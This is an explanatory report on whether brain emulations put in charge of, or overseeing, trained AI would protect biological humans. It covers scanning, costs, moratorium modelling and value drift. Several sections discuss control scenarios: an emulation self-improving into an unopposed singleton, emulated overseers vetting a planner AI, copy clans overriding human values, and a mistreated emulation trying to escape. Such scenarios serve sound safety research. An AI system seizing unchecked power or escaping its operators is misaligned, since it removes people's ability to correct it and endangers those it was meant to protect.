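# Would AI Controlled by Emulated Human Minds Protect Biological Humans?

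## What would it mean for emulated human minds to control AI?

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the processing of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. It is also called an "upload" or "em", and the person whose brain was copied is called the "original". No human emulation exists. The most advanced model of a whole animal copies the basic movements of a millimetre-long worm and cannot learn, according to djbinder's memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026).

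Some writers on AI safety propose that emulations should run or oversee advanced AI. They argue that an AI system produced by machine learning or engineering (a trained AI) may acquire goals that nobody wanted, while an emulation would start with human values. But people with human values have often treated the powerless badly, and an emulation that multiplied, sped up and grew rich could hold more power over others than any person ever has. Copying a brain copies its weaknesses as well as its strengths, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience could offer the field.

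### How a brain would become a program

Suppose a hospital administrator named Halina Brandt, who has a reputation for fairness, is dying and volunteers for emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford, divides the work into three parts: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

For the scan, technicians preserve Brandt's brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and image the slices in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. This destroys the brain, and djbinder doubts that any method could collect this much detail from a living one.

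Software then traces the wiring and estimates the properties of each connection. To run the resulting map as a program, researchers also need the rules by which neurons compute and change. djbinder calls finding these rules functionalization. Biophysicists know a good deal about how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but much less about how connections strengthen, weaken, form and vanish over hours and days. A program with only the fast rules might act plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it could not hold any kind of office. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* reserves the term whole brain emulation for a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales.

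Finally, a computer runs the model, together with some kind of body and surroundings. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected that an upload without any connection to the world would go mad.

Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how brains produce thought. Hanson compares it to porting software, since a programmer who knows a program's language well can move the program to a new machine without understanding how it works. But emulation does require that the finest details of the brain's chemistry affect behaviour only through their summed effects. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, and say emulation would be infeasible if it were false.

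They also define the difference between an emulation and a mere simulation. Describe a brain by its state x at time t, a rule f that turns the present state and the incoming signals I into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its update rule is also f, though its states may be labelled differently. Brains are probably chaotic, so small differences grow and no program would track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the program's error stays below the brain's own noise. By this standard, Brandt's emulation has to make a decision that Brandt might have made on a given Tuesday, even if it isn't the one she would have made.

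The same distinction separates an emulation from a chatbot that imitates someone. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, classes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as simulations. Their training starts from random parameters and adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Given enough of Brandt's letters, such a model would also predict her word choices and opinions, but nothing inside it would correspond to her neurons. It would have to handle a decision unlike anything she wrote about by using patterns in text, most of it by other people. An emulation is supposed to preserve the dispositions she never put into words. The distinction may eventually blur, since Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argues that an AI that kept learning about a person in ever finer detail would eventually act as an emulation of her.

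### What changes when a person is software

Brandt slept, aged, and could be in only one place at a time. Her emulation is a file and a running process, so whoever controls the computer can do things to it that nobody can do to a person.

The most important of these is copying. An operator reads out the emulation's state and writes it into a second machine. The two minds start with identical memories and become less alike as their experiences differ. The copy can start work at once, without a childhood or training. Emulations copied from the same original form a clan, and Hanson already recognized the legal puzzles clans raise, such as which copies to punish when one commits a crime.

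An operator can also pause an emulation or restart it from a saved backup. A backup protects the emulation against the loss of its machine, but it also lets someone discard everything that has happened to the emulation since the backup was made. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon describes saving a person at a moment of peak productivity and rebooting when the mood passes. She adds, half joking, that Big Brother could do the same to keep a person's goals in a particular arrangement.

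An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. At a hundred times human speed, it lives through a hundred days of subjective time in one calendar day. Hanson worked through an example at about 260 times human speed, but djbinder expects the first emulations to be slow and expensive.

Editing is the least certain of the new powers. The brain did not evolve as modules that an engineer could swap out, and Salamon compares it to spaghetti code. She still expects people to try variations and copy the ones that work, and warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

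Whoever controls the hardware has all these powers, and that may not be the emulation. Hanson imagined pirates stealing a copy and torturing millions of duplicates into slave labour, leaving no physical evidence. An emulation described as "in control of AI" could therefore have more reach than any ruler in history, or it could just as well be a captive whose owner restarts it until it gives the answer the owner wants.

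Whether an emulation would feel anything, and whether Brandt's would really be Brandt, are old and open questions in philosophy. The safety question can be studied without answering them because it concerns what emulations would do, and an emulation that felt nothing could still sign an eviction order or refuse to. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that no strong metaphysical assumption has to be true for an emulation to fill a human job, or even for people who knew the original to be unable to tell the two apart.

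### Where the idea came from

In his essay, Hanson asked what would follow if engineers learned to copy brains before they learned to write human-level AI from scratch. He focused on economics, treating uploads as workers and the ability to copy them as the main source of change. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that set aside social consequences and concentrated on whether brain emulation could work.

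The safety proposals came soon after. At a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, an informal poll found that the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of human-level AI safer. Salamon reports the poll in the abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*. The poll recorded only the beliefs of a self-selected group, but the abstract also gives arguments. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones*, was more guarded. He wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. Scanning a brain does not guarantee any of these three conditions.

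In 2026, djbinder divided hopes for emulation into two kinds. Emulation might be an alternative route to very powerful AI, with better values built in, or a way to get far more trusted human thinking done during a dangerous period.

### Four ways to put Halina Brandt in charge

Suppose a government owns a trained AI, the planner, that plans its hospitals, power grid and research. The government wants to put Brandt's emulation in charge of the planner. This could mean at least four things, and people debating the question often conflate them.

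The emulation might become the superintelligence itself by repeatedly acquiring more hardware, editing its own workings and testing the result, until no person, company or AI could oppose it. The planner would then become a tool or be discarded. Wyeth calls this case the singleton limit, a singleton being an agent with no rival. Wyeth expects the emulation of a psychologically normal person to want its original to survive and to guard her carefully, and would count harm by some later, improved version as an unintended failure on the emulation's part. That may be right, but an unintended failure would be just as fatal, and nobody would be left who could correct it.

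A more modest plan keeps the planner as the stronger mind and makes Brandt's emulation one of its overseers. Copies of Brandt and emulations of other people read the planner's proposals together and approve or veto them. Speed is the main attraction. If a proposal arrives at nine in the morning and needs an answer by noon, overseers running at a hundred times human speed have twelve and a half subjective days to study it. Salamon's abstract includes this reason among three. The first is that fast and numerous emulations could more easily monitor less humanlike AI. The second is that psychologists already know something about people, so institutions could select candidates and design incentives in advance. The third is that emulations that think fast relative to their computers would have reason to work out the theory of a new AI before building it by brute force.

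That last point means the overseers could also work as researchers. Salamon imagines a leading project with a four-year head start over its rivals. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have four thousand subjective years in that time to design safety measures. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work*, a later discussion among researchers, also considers running safety researchers faster. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes combining imperfect uploads with narrow AI, meaning systems that are good at limited tasks, to create a global watchman deliberately kept below superintelligence. Turchin reasons that a superintelligent watchman would bring back all the original control problems.

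The government could also have the planner follow Brandt's judgement without giving her emulation any office. It would define the planner's goal as whatever she would settle on if she had vast computing power and as much time as she wanted to think. Paul Christiano proposed a goal of this kind in *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012). The planner might never run the emulation, since it can reason about what she would probably conclude. When Christiano published the details in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he said he did not consider the scheme an adequate solution to the control problem.

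In Hanson's scenario, Brandt's emulation is a good administrator, and hospitals want more like it. Copies multiply until wages fall and her clan runs a large share of the world's hospitals, though nobody appointed her to that role. Other clans come to dominate law, engineering and finance. Emulations then control AI in the loose sense that people do now, by owning and staffing the firms that build and use it, and no single copy needs much power. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might solve problems of global coordination, but they might also override human values.

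An argument about one of these arrangements often does not apply to another. Wyeth's case for the singleton depends on one mind's affection for the human it was copied from and leaves out competition, because a singleton has no competitors. In the emulation economy, a copy of Brandt that spends its earnings on strangers may lose its place to one that does not. One arrangement may also turn into another. Salamon holds that emulation is not a stable state, because if human researchers can design a human-level AI, emulated researchers can design one sooner. A committee of emulations overseeing AI could lose control to a superintelligence within months.

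### What protection could mean

Brandt's brother, Tomas, has no implants and has never been scanned. He can represent the biological humans in this report's question, people who have neither become emulations nor substantially enhanced themselves. Protecting him could mean any of three things.

The lowest level is survival, which means that Tomas lives out his life and nobody takes away the food, air and land he needs. The next is secure property and income, which means that nobody takes his flat, pension or savings by force or by rewriting the law, and that they bring in enough to live on. The highest is political voice, which means that Tomas takes part in the decisions that bind him and has some chance of changing the result.

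An arrangement can provide one level of protection but not the next. In Wyeth's singleton, which is designed around survival, the emulation gives its original "carefully and somewhat wisely chosen" protections and privileges, and she has only as much say in them as it allows. People could also keep their property but lose their political voice. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once voters can copy themselves. If Tomas lives in a city of a million people and his sister's clan registers two million copies, he keeps his flat and his ballot, but the clan wins every election and could tax the flat away.

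Wyeth's most confident claim, called weak upload sufficiency, is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. But a scan that slices the brain leaves no living original. Halina Brandt is dead, so her emulation cannot protect her. The people who need its protection are Tomas, whom it remembers, and several billion others it has never met.

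## Could brain emulation arrive in time to matter?

Putting Halina Brandt's emulation in charge of the planner helps Tomas only if the emulation exists before trained AI becomes too powerful for anyone to control. At the end of 2026, that looks unlikely. Neuroscientists can map the wiring of a fruit fly's whole brain, but they cannot yet emulate the fly. A human emulation is probably decades away unless trained AI does much of the work.

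### Flies, worms and a viral video

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Some record the activity of living brains, some map the wiring of dead ones, and some build models to fit both kinds of data.

Of the steps toward emulation, mapping has advanced furthest. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the connectome, or full wiring diagram, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In September 2026 another consortium published the connectome of a male's brain and nerve cord, which together have 166,700 neurons. This took 44 person-years even with AI tracing the neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). That is about half an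 hour of human work per neuron. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or take a different form in them, yet the team links these neurons to distinct male and female responses to the same stimulus. A map that got a few per cent of neurons wrong might therefore describe an animal that behaves quite differently.

Researchers have densely mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest mouse fragment is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole brain. The largest human fragment is the same size, roughly a millionth of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

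Recording brain activity lags behind mapping brain structure. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire, even in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep this out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer what a human neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, and they don't yet know how.

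In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that the company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon's engineers described their work more modestly in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Their program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 very simple neurons, wired according to the FlyWire map. The program then reads a handful of the thousand-odd neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and translates their activity into orders such as "go forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The engineers set by hand how strongly each neuron they read affects,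 say, turning speed.

So the controllers produce much of what impressed viewers. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have made much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the point with an experiment in which her team attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination by trial and reward until the fly walked. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" when the neuroscience news site The Transmitter asked him about the criticism for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

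Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is right. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes emulation research, argues that testers must also check whether the model's small circuits reproduce known biological patterns. By that standard, a program that talked just like Brandt in an interview would still have to pass this harder test.

The fly's most serious shortcoming here is that it cannot learn. Eon's engineers write that plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing", along with internal states such as hunger. A better connectome would not supply them, because it only records the wiring of one dead animal at a single moment.

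Forecasts reflect these gaps. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Schons puts the first convincing mouse model in the 2030s, at about a billion dollars, and the first human one in the late 2040s, at tens of billions. Those dates assume early success with a smaller animal, and he says the human one could be delayed by 20 to 50 years. djbinder adds that even this human emulation seems to be a generic brain that cannot learn, which would not be Brandt. A new Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain doesn't obviously change these forecasts. It will train a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its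 feasibility.

Trained AI is advancing much faster. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the length that models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. The earliest date for the fly is three years away, long enough for ten doublings. If the trend lasted, which it may not, models could then handle tasks that take a skilled person more than a decade. djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, so on almost any published forecast it would arrive before emulation.

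### From a scan to a working person

But human-level AI could speed up neuroscience, and emulation might soon follow. djbinder's memo estimates how long each remaining step would take.

Brain emulation first requires a scan. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At about 100 bits per synapse, a description of the wiring would fill about two petabytes, a small amount for a data centre. Collecting the data is harder, because microscopes have to resolve details of about 15 nanometres throughout 1.2 litres of tissue. Electron microscopes can do this, but they show shape and very little chemistry, and djbinder estimates that the scan would cost around $100 billion at current prices.

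A cheaper method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve synapses, and fluorescent antibodies can mark the receptor proteins. Technicians would cut Brandt's brain into 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks. Finishing in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and cost perhaps $4 billion in total. These estimates depend on combining the fastest existing optics with the best existing tissue preparation, which nobody has done. With the equipment that has produced such images so far, the scan would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

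Software must then trace every neuron through the images. Experts spent over three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's errors in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. djbinder assumes that advanced AI makes this step nearly free. That's a big assumption, since a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the roughly $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish projects, but it is probably the safest one in the memo. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods cut key tracing errors at least tenfold, and Jain and Lichtman, in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping.

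Functionalization, finding the rules that neurons follow, is much less certain. To find the slow rules that govern learning, researchers need many observations of how a neuron of a known type and starting state changes over a known time in response to known inputs. They can't watch synapses closely enough in a living brain, so they would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine the result. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what researchers would need, because nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

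Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, even if a very capable AI runs the experiments. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid the wait, but a simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI might find far better algorithms. The rules learned from these measurements should at least be reusable from one person to the next, because most differences between people seem to lie in their wiring.

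djbinder thinks a responsible project would next scan, emulate and test at least one mouse, and perhaps monkeys too, before scanning a human. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the technicians forgot to stain Brandt's brain for a protein that later turned out to matter, they could not scan it again.

The memo allows three to twelve months for functionalization, two to four for the mouse and two to four for the human scan. Each step depends on the one before, so the total is seven to twenty months. djbinder considers more than twelve months realistic and calls a total of about six months very optimistic, since it assumes that everything works first time and requires around $10 billion of equipment spending. The memo concludes that emulation could arrive several years after human-level AI, but probably not several months after.

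### What an emulation would cost to run

djbinder's estimate of the cost of running a scanned brain starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' data that divides each neuron into five compartments. Running the model at the speed of a living brain takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. Most of these operations are unnecessary, because the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, while a typical neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would need far fewer operations.

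Memory then becomes the limit. The computer must store a synapse's state even when the synapse is idle. After engineers drop the weakest connections, the remaining states, including the data needed for learning, take up about two petabytes. Nvidia's H100 AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them takes 25,000 chips, though djbinder uses a round figure of 20,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips bring the cost of Brandt's emulation to $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

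According to the memo, the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that, equivalent to 400,000 H100s, would be enough for 20 emulations.

| Case | Memory needed | H100-class chips | Cost per hour | Emulations on 1% of world compute, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: keep every connection | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 10 |
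| Central: drop some weak connections | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 20 |
| Optimistic: drop most weak connections | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 40 |

Speed has a separate limit. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and all 20,000 chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. Each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds just to update them. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step. At five times human speed they have 20, which leaves some time to exchange signals, but at ten times they have only 10, which is too short even for the updates.

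The earlier proposals assumed much faster emulations. At five times human speed, overseers with a three-hour morning to judge the planner's proposal would get fifteen subjective hours, compared with twelve and a half days at a hundred times human speed. Testing would also be slower, since checking that an emulation stays sane for a subjective year would take more than ten weeks.

These figures depend on uncertain assumptions. The five-compartment neuron is a guess about how much detail matters. Dropping weak connections is standard practice in ordinary neural networks, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work afterward. The savings from updating synapses only when needed come from tests on single chips, and sending signals between thousands of machines could cancel much of the gain. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about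 1/120 of real-time speed. djbinder's estimate requires a more detailed model to run at least 120 times faster on a similar number of chips.

Other assumptions may be too pessimistic. Chips with 288 gigabytes of memory already exist, so about 7,000 of them could hold the emulation in the central case, although each chip would then have more neurons to update and would cost more to rent.

The largest saving might come from distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate the emulation or regions of it. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. One H100 chip can perform about that many on the calculations that suit it best. If distillation ever reduced an emulation's computation to that level, and memory were not the limit, each emulation would cost a few dollars an hour to run, and 1% of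 the world's chips could run hundreds of thousands of them.

djbinder thinks engineers could probably distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a tolerable cost, but is much less confident about how someone's beliefs develop over months or years. The network would have to learn that from long runs of the full emulation, at about $70 million per subjective year. And by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition the result would be only a simulation of Brandt, because it would no longer follow her brain's update rule. The cheaper she became, the less anyone could assume that her values had come through.

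Without distillation, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional, and the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. These costs would rule out an economy of emulated workers like Hanson's, or a team of emulated researchers thinking for thousands of years. But a panel of twenty emulated overseers would cost about $7 billion a year, which a large government could afford if it believed that only human minds should do the job. djbinder doubts that these overseers would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI, or add much to living officials with AI tools.

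### Why the case needs a moratorium

If human-level AI comes first and emulation needs another year or more, trained AI must not improve in the meantime. Otherwise Brandt's emulation would be overseeing a planner that had already improved for a year. Companies and governments are unlikely to all hold back voluntarily, because trained AI would be cheaper than emulation and easier to improve. djbinder therefore thinks the case for emulation is strongest under a global moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more powerful trained AI.

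A moratorium might not last, and money spent on emulation now might help it arrive before the collapse. djbinder's memo puts a number on this. Suppose a moratorium has a constant hazard h of collapsing each month, so that it survives for t months with probability e^(−ht). Emulations would take T months to build, and earlier investment shortens this by D months. The investment changes the outcome only if the moratorium collapses after the new, earlier completion date and before the old one. The probability of that is

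e^(−h(T−D)) − e^(−hT) = e^(−hT)(e^(hD) − 1) ≈ hDe^(−hT)

where the approximation holds as long as hD is small.

The gain vanishes at both extremes. If the moratorium is solid, emulations arrive in time anyway. If it is very fragile, it collapses before either date. To find the best case in between, differentiate with respect to h and set the result to zero:

De^(−hT)(1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

Early investment helps most when the moratorium is expected to last as long as it takes to build emulations. Substituting h = 1/T gives a maximum gain of D/(eT), which is about 0.9% for D = 0.3 months and T = 12 months. The gain falls to 0.4% if the moratorium is expected to last five years, and to 0.2% if it is expected to last three months. djbinder settles on 0.3% as a reasonable figure.

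The formula is sound, but the answer depends almost entirely on its inputs. The 0.3 months is djbinder's guess at what $100 million would buy. djbinder assumes that if human-level AI is five years away, everything the whole field does before then will save one month, and that $100 million would pay for 30% of that. The reasoning is that advanced AI would quickly redo most of what today's researchers could achieve. Someone who thought that early work on the learning rules could save three months would get a much higher maximum gain, about 9%.

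djbinder goes on to assume a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that world politics then permits a moratorium, and a cut of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. Multiplying everything together, $100 million lowers the risk by about three in a million. These inputs are guesses too, and the memo calls the whole exercise deliberately stylized.

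A build time (T) of twelve months is realistic only if AI well beyond human experts designs the experiments and traces the neurons. A cautious moratorium would stop trained AI before it reached that level, so T would be much longer. At a hazard of 1/12 a month, a moratorium has a 37% chance of lasting twelve months but only a 0.7% chance of lasting five years. The plan therefore requires the world to stop AI development at a level where AI can solve the biology of learning and people can still control it, and nobody knows whether such a level exists.

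### The danger of getting halfway

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished human emulation would be well worth its risks, but objects to what researchers would produce along the way.

Emulation requires many separate achievements, some much harder than others, and researchers will reach the easier ones first, perhaps decades before the last. In the meantime they will have partial emulations, programs that reproduce some of the brain's abilities but not a whole person. The essay counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as one. A project whose partial emulations are too weak to be useful is still far from its goal. Once they are powerful, AI companies will want them, and those companies are better than anyone at turning new ideas about intelligence into products. The essay concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the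 problem would make the world more dangerous, and that most projects would end up in that range.

It also warns against training a neural network to fill in parts of the brain that a team can't measure. Training finds something that works, which may differ from what the person had. Brunton's worm-driven fly is a small example, where training produced a fly's walk from a worm, which has no legs. A human emulation with many such patches might be a capable mind whose values weren't copied from anyone.

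Investment in brain-inspired AI shows demand for knowledge about the brain, though not that the knowledge will be useful. Flourish, a startup that develops AI models inspired by the brain, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company wants models that use far less power than today's.

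One reply is that researchers could map the brain's wiring without studying its learning rules, but a working emulation would need those rules. Steven Byrnes has argued that connectomics is good for AI safety, and the essay partly supports this view because a wiring diagram does not contain the brain's learning algorithm. Without the learning rules, however, the project would, according to the essay, end with something like a one-minute human, about as useful as existing language models.

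Another reply is that the project could keep everything secret until the emulation is finished. According to the essay, no project is likely to stay secret for so many years, and the memo's figures support this. The scan alone would require about 16,000 microscopes and as many workers as a large factory, while the world has fewer than 500 specialists, who all know one another's work or soon would. Even without a leak, rivals would learn where to look once they heard that something had worked.

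djbinder's reply is that the effect is tiny. Neuroscience contributes perhaps 3% of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplied together, these come to 0.21%, or about 0.8 of a day for each year of AI progress. The memo's range runs from 0.2 to 4 days, and djbinder thinks the likeliest contribution is zero, since the major advances of recent years owed almost nothing to brains.

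The essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but attributes this to neuroscience not yet being advanced enough to offer much worth taking. On that view, the past average is a poor guide to a project that was close to succeeding. The two estimates also differ in scope, since djbinder estimates the effect of an extra $100 million, while the essay's concern is a programme big enough to work.

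Timing weakens both the case for emulation and the essay's argument. If trained AI reaches human level long before anyone understands how brains learn, partial emulations will do little to improve it. Partial emulations would be most dangerous under a moratorium, when emulation also has the most to offer, because a powerful one would give companies and governments a new reason to cheat.

djbinder's formula shows how little cheating it would take to cancel the benefit. Saving D months raises the chance of finishing in time by about hDe^(−hT), while raising the monthly hazard by a small amount δ lowers it by about δTe^(−hT). The two are equal when δ/h = D/T. With the memo's figures, that is 0.3/12, or 2.5%. If the research pushed the moratorium's hazard from 8.3% a month to just over 8.5%, it would have undone its own head start.

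## Would an emulation keep the values of the person who was scanned?

Every plan to put Halina Brandt's emulation in charge of the planner assumes that the emulation would still care about what she cared about. Cole Wyeth's essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives the strongest argument that it would. In its opening thought experiment, someone's brain is scanned and the copy runs faster than the original, so there is now a stronger mind and a weaker one that want largely the same things. Wyeth calls this an existence proof because even one possible pair like this would show that a stronger mind need not be indifferent or hostile to a weaker one.

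Wyeth argues mostly from his own case. He thinks that if he were an emulation, he would feel a strong sentimental attachment to his original, and he expects the original to root for the more capable copy. Both would want to protect the same family and friends and to prevent human extinction. He adds that the emulation would have to be treated well, since one forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take back the life it remembers as its own. He says he would never exploit his emulation, and that he already half-seriously practises for the situation by not squashing bugs.

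This evidence is one man's prediction of how he would behave in a situation nobody has ever been in. Still, it is hard to fault the claim that a faithful copy, if its operators treat it decently, starts out with the original's affections, which usually include some concern for oneself. But the copy may not be faithful, its operators may not treat it decently, and its affections may change over time.

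### Weak and strong upload sufficiency

Wyeth makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, weak upload sufficiency, is that an emulation would care at least a little about its original. He barely defends it, saying that he has never seen a solid argument against it. When a reader pressed him, he added that he feels protective of the man he was 10 or 15 years ago and can hardly imagine letting anyone kill that man. He concedes that incompetent operators could make an emulation stop caring, for example by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane.

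Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with the person who was scanned. On this view, the emulation could even act purely on the wishes that person had before the scan, with no special concern for itself. Wyeth thinks this is approximately true of some people and false of others.

His clearest counterexample is torture, which could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. He expects this to be rare, but that depends on who controls the computer, not on the emulation's character.

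Self-centred values cause a less obvious problem. Suppose Brandt wants the hospital to treat poor patients fairly, and also wants to be the person who runs it. The first wish doesn't mention her, so she and her emulation can pursue it together. Philosophers call the second wish indexical, because its content depends on who has it. A perfect copy would also think "I want to run the hospital", but "I" would refer to the copy, and only one of them can have the job. When a wish is indexical in this way, a more accurate scan makes the emulation a more determined rival. Wyeth hopes that an emulation's values could be "re-centred" on the emulation, but concedes that this can fail when the values are highly indexical.

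Wyeth also expects an emulation made from a single scan to drift gradually from its original's state of mind, so it would have to keep studying her even to know what she wanted. He suspects that under most conditions strong sufficiency eventually decays into weak sufficiency, and sometimes into something worse, so near-perfect alignment probably wouldn't last.

### Slightly wrong rules for learning

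The learning rules are the hardest part of a brain to work out, so the first emulations would probably match the original person better over seconds than over months. Errors in the firing rules seem less harmful, since people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Errors in the learning rules are more dangerous because they accumulate.

Brandt's experience might strengthen a synapse 100 times a day and weaken it 100 times a day, by 0.1% each time, leaving its strength about level. If the program made each strengthening 1% too large (0.101% instead of 0.1%), the synapse would gain less than a thousandth of a per cent in ten subjective minutes, and no interviewer would notice. But it would gain about 0.1% a day, and after a subjective year it would be 44% stronger than it should be. These figures are invented, and real neurons have mechanisms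 that limit runaway changes in their connections, but the program would have to reproduce those mechanisms accurately too.

This exposes a weakness in Sandberg and Bostrom's standard of keeping the error below the brain's own noise. Noise pushes in random directions and partly cancels out, so over n days it grows in proportion to √n. A consistent error grows in proportion to n. If the noise on a typical day is σ and the consistent error is b, the error catches up when

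nb = σ√n, so n = (σ/b)²

A steady daily error a hundred times smaller than the daily noise would go undetected in almost any short test, but its accumulated effect would match that of the noise after 10,000 subjective days, or about 27 years. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would reach that point in a little over three calendar months.

Nobody can yet observe what a wrong learning rule does to a person's character. The effects of drugs that act on one type of receptor throughout the brain are a rough substitute, since taking such a drug is a bit like setting one constant wrong in a program. The comparison is imperfect because doctors choose doses large enough to have an effect, while a modelling error might be much smaller or much larger.

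The most worrying results concern dopamine agonists, which treat Parkinson's disease by imitating the chemical messenger dopamine. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years, looking for disorders such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Among patients who had no such disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who ever took an agonist developed one within five years, against 12.4% of those who never took one. The second figure is uncertain (about 5% to 30%) because few patients avoided the drugs. Doctors did not assign the treatments at random, but a causal effect is likely because the risk rose with both dose and duration, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the drug.

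A man who starts gambling away his pension because of his medication can still talk like himself and remember his daughter's birthday. His doctor can also stop the medication. An emulation with an equivalent error would have it from the first day, and its operators would have to notice that it differed from the scanned person before they could look for the cause.

Antidepressants can alter character in a more welcome direction. *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009) reports a trial in which 120 patients took paroxetine and 60 took a placebo. Among patients whose depression had improved by the same amount, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion as those on the placebo. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*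 similarly reports that paroxetine's effect on neuroticism remained after controlling for psychological symptoms. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports no major direct effect on neuroticism from a related drug in healthy relatives of depressed patients, but those volunteers had little neuroticism to begin with. If the effects of modelling errors also vary from person to person, an error that did no harm to the first emulation could still change the second.

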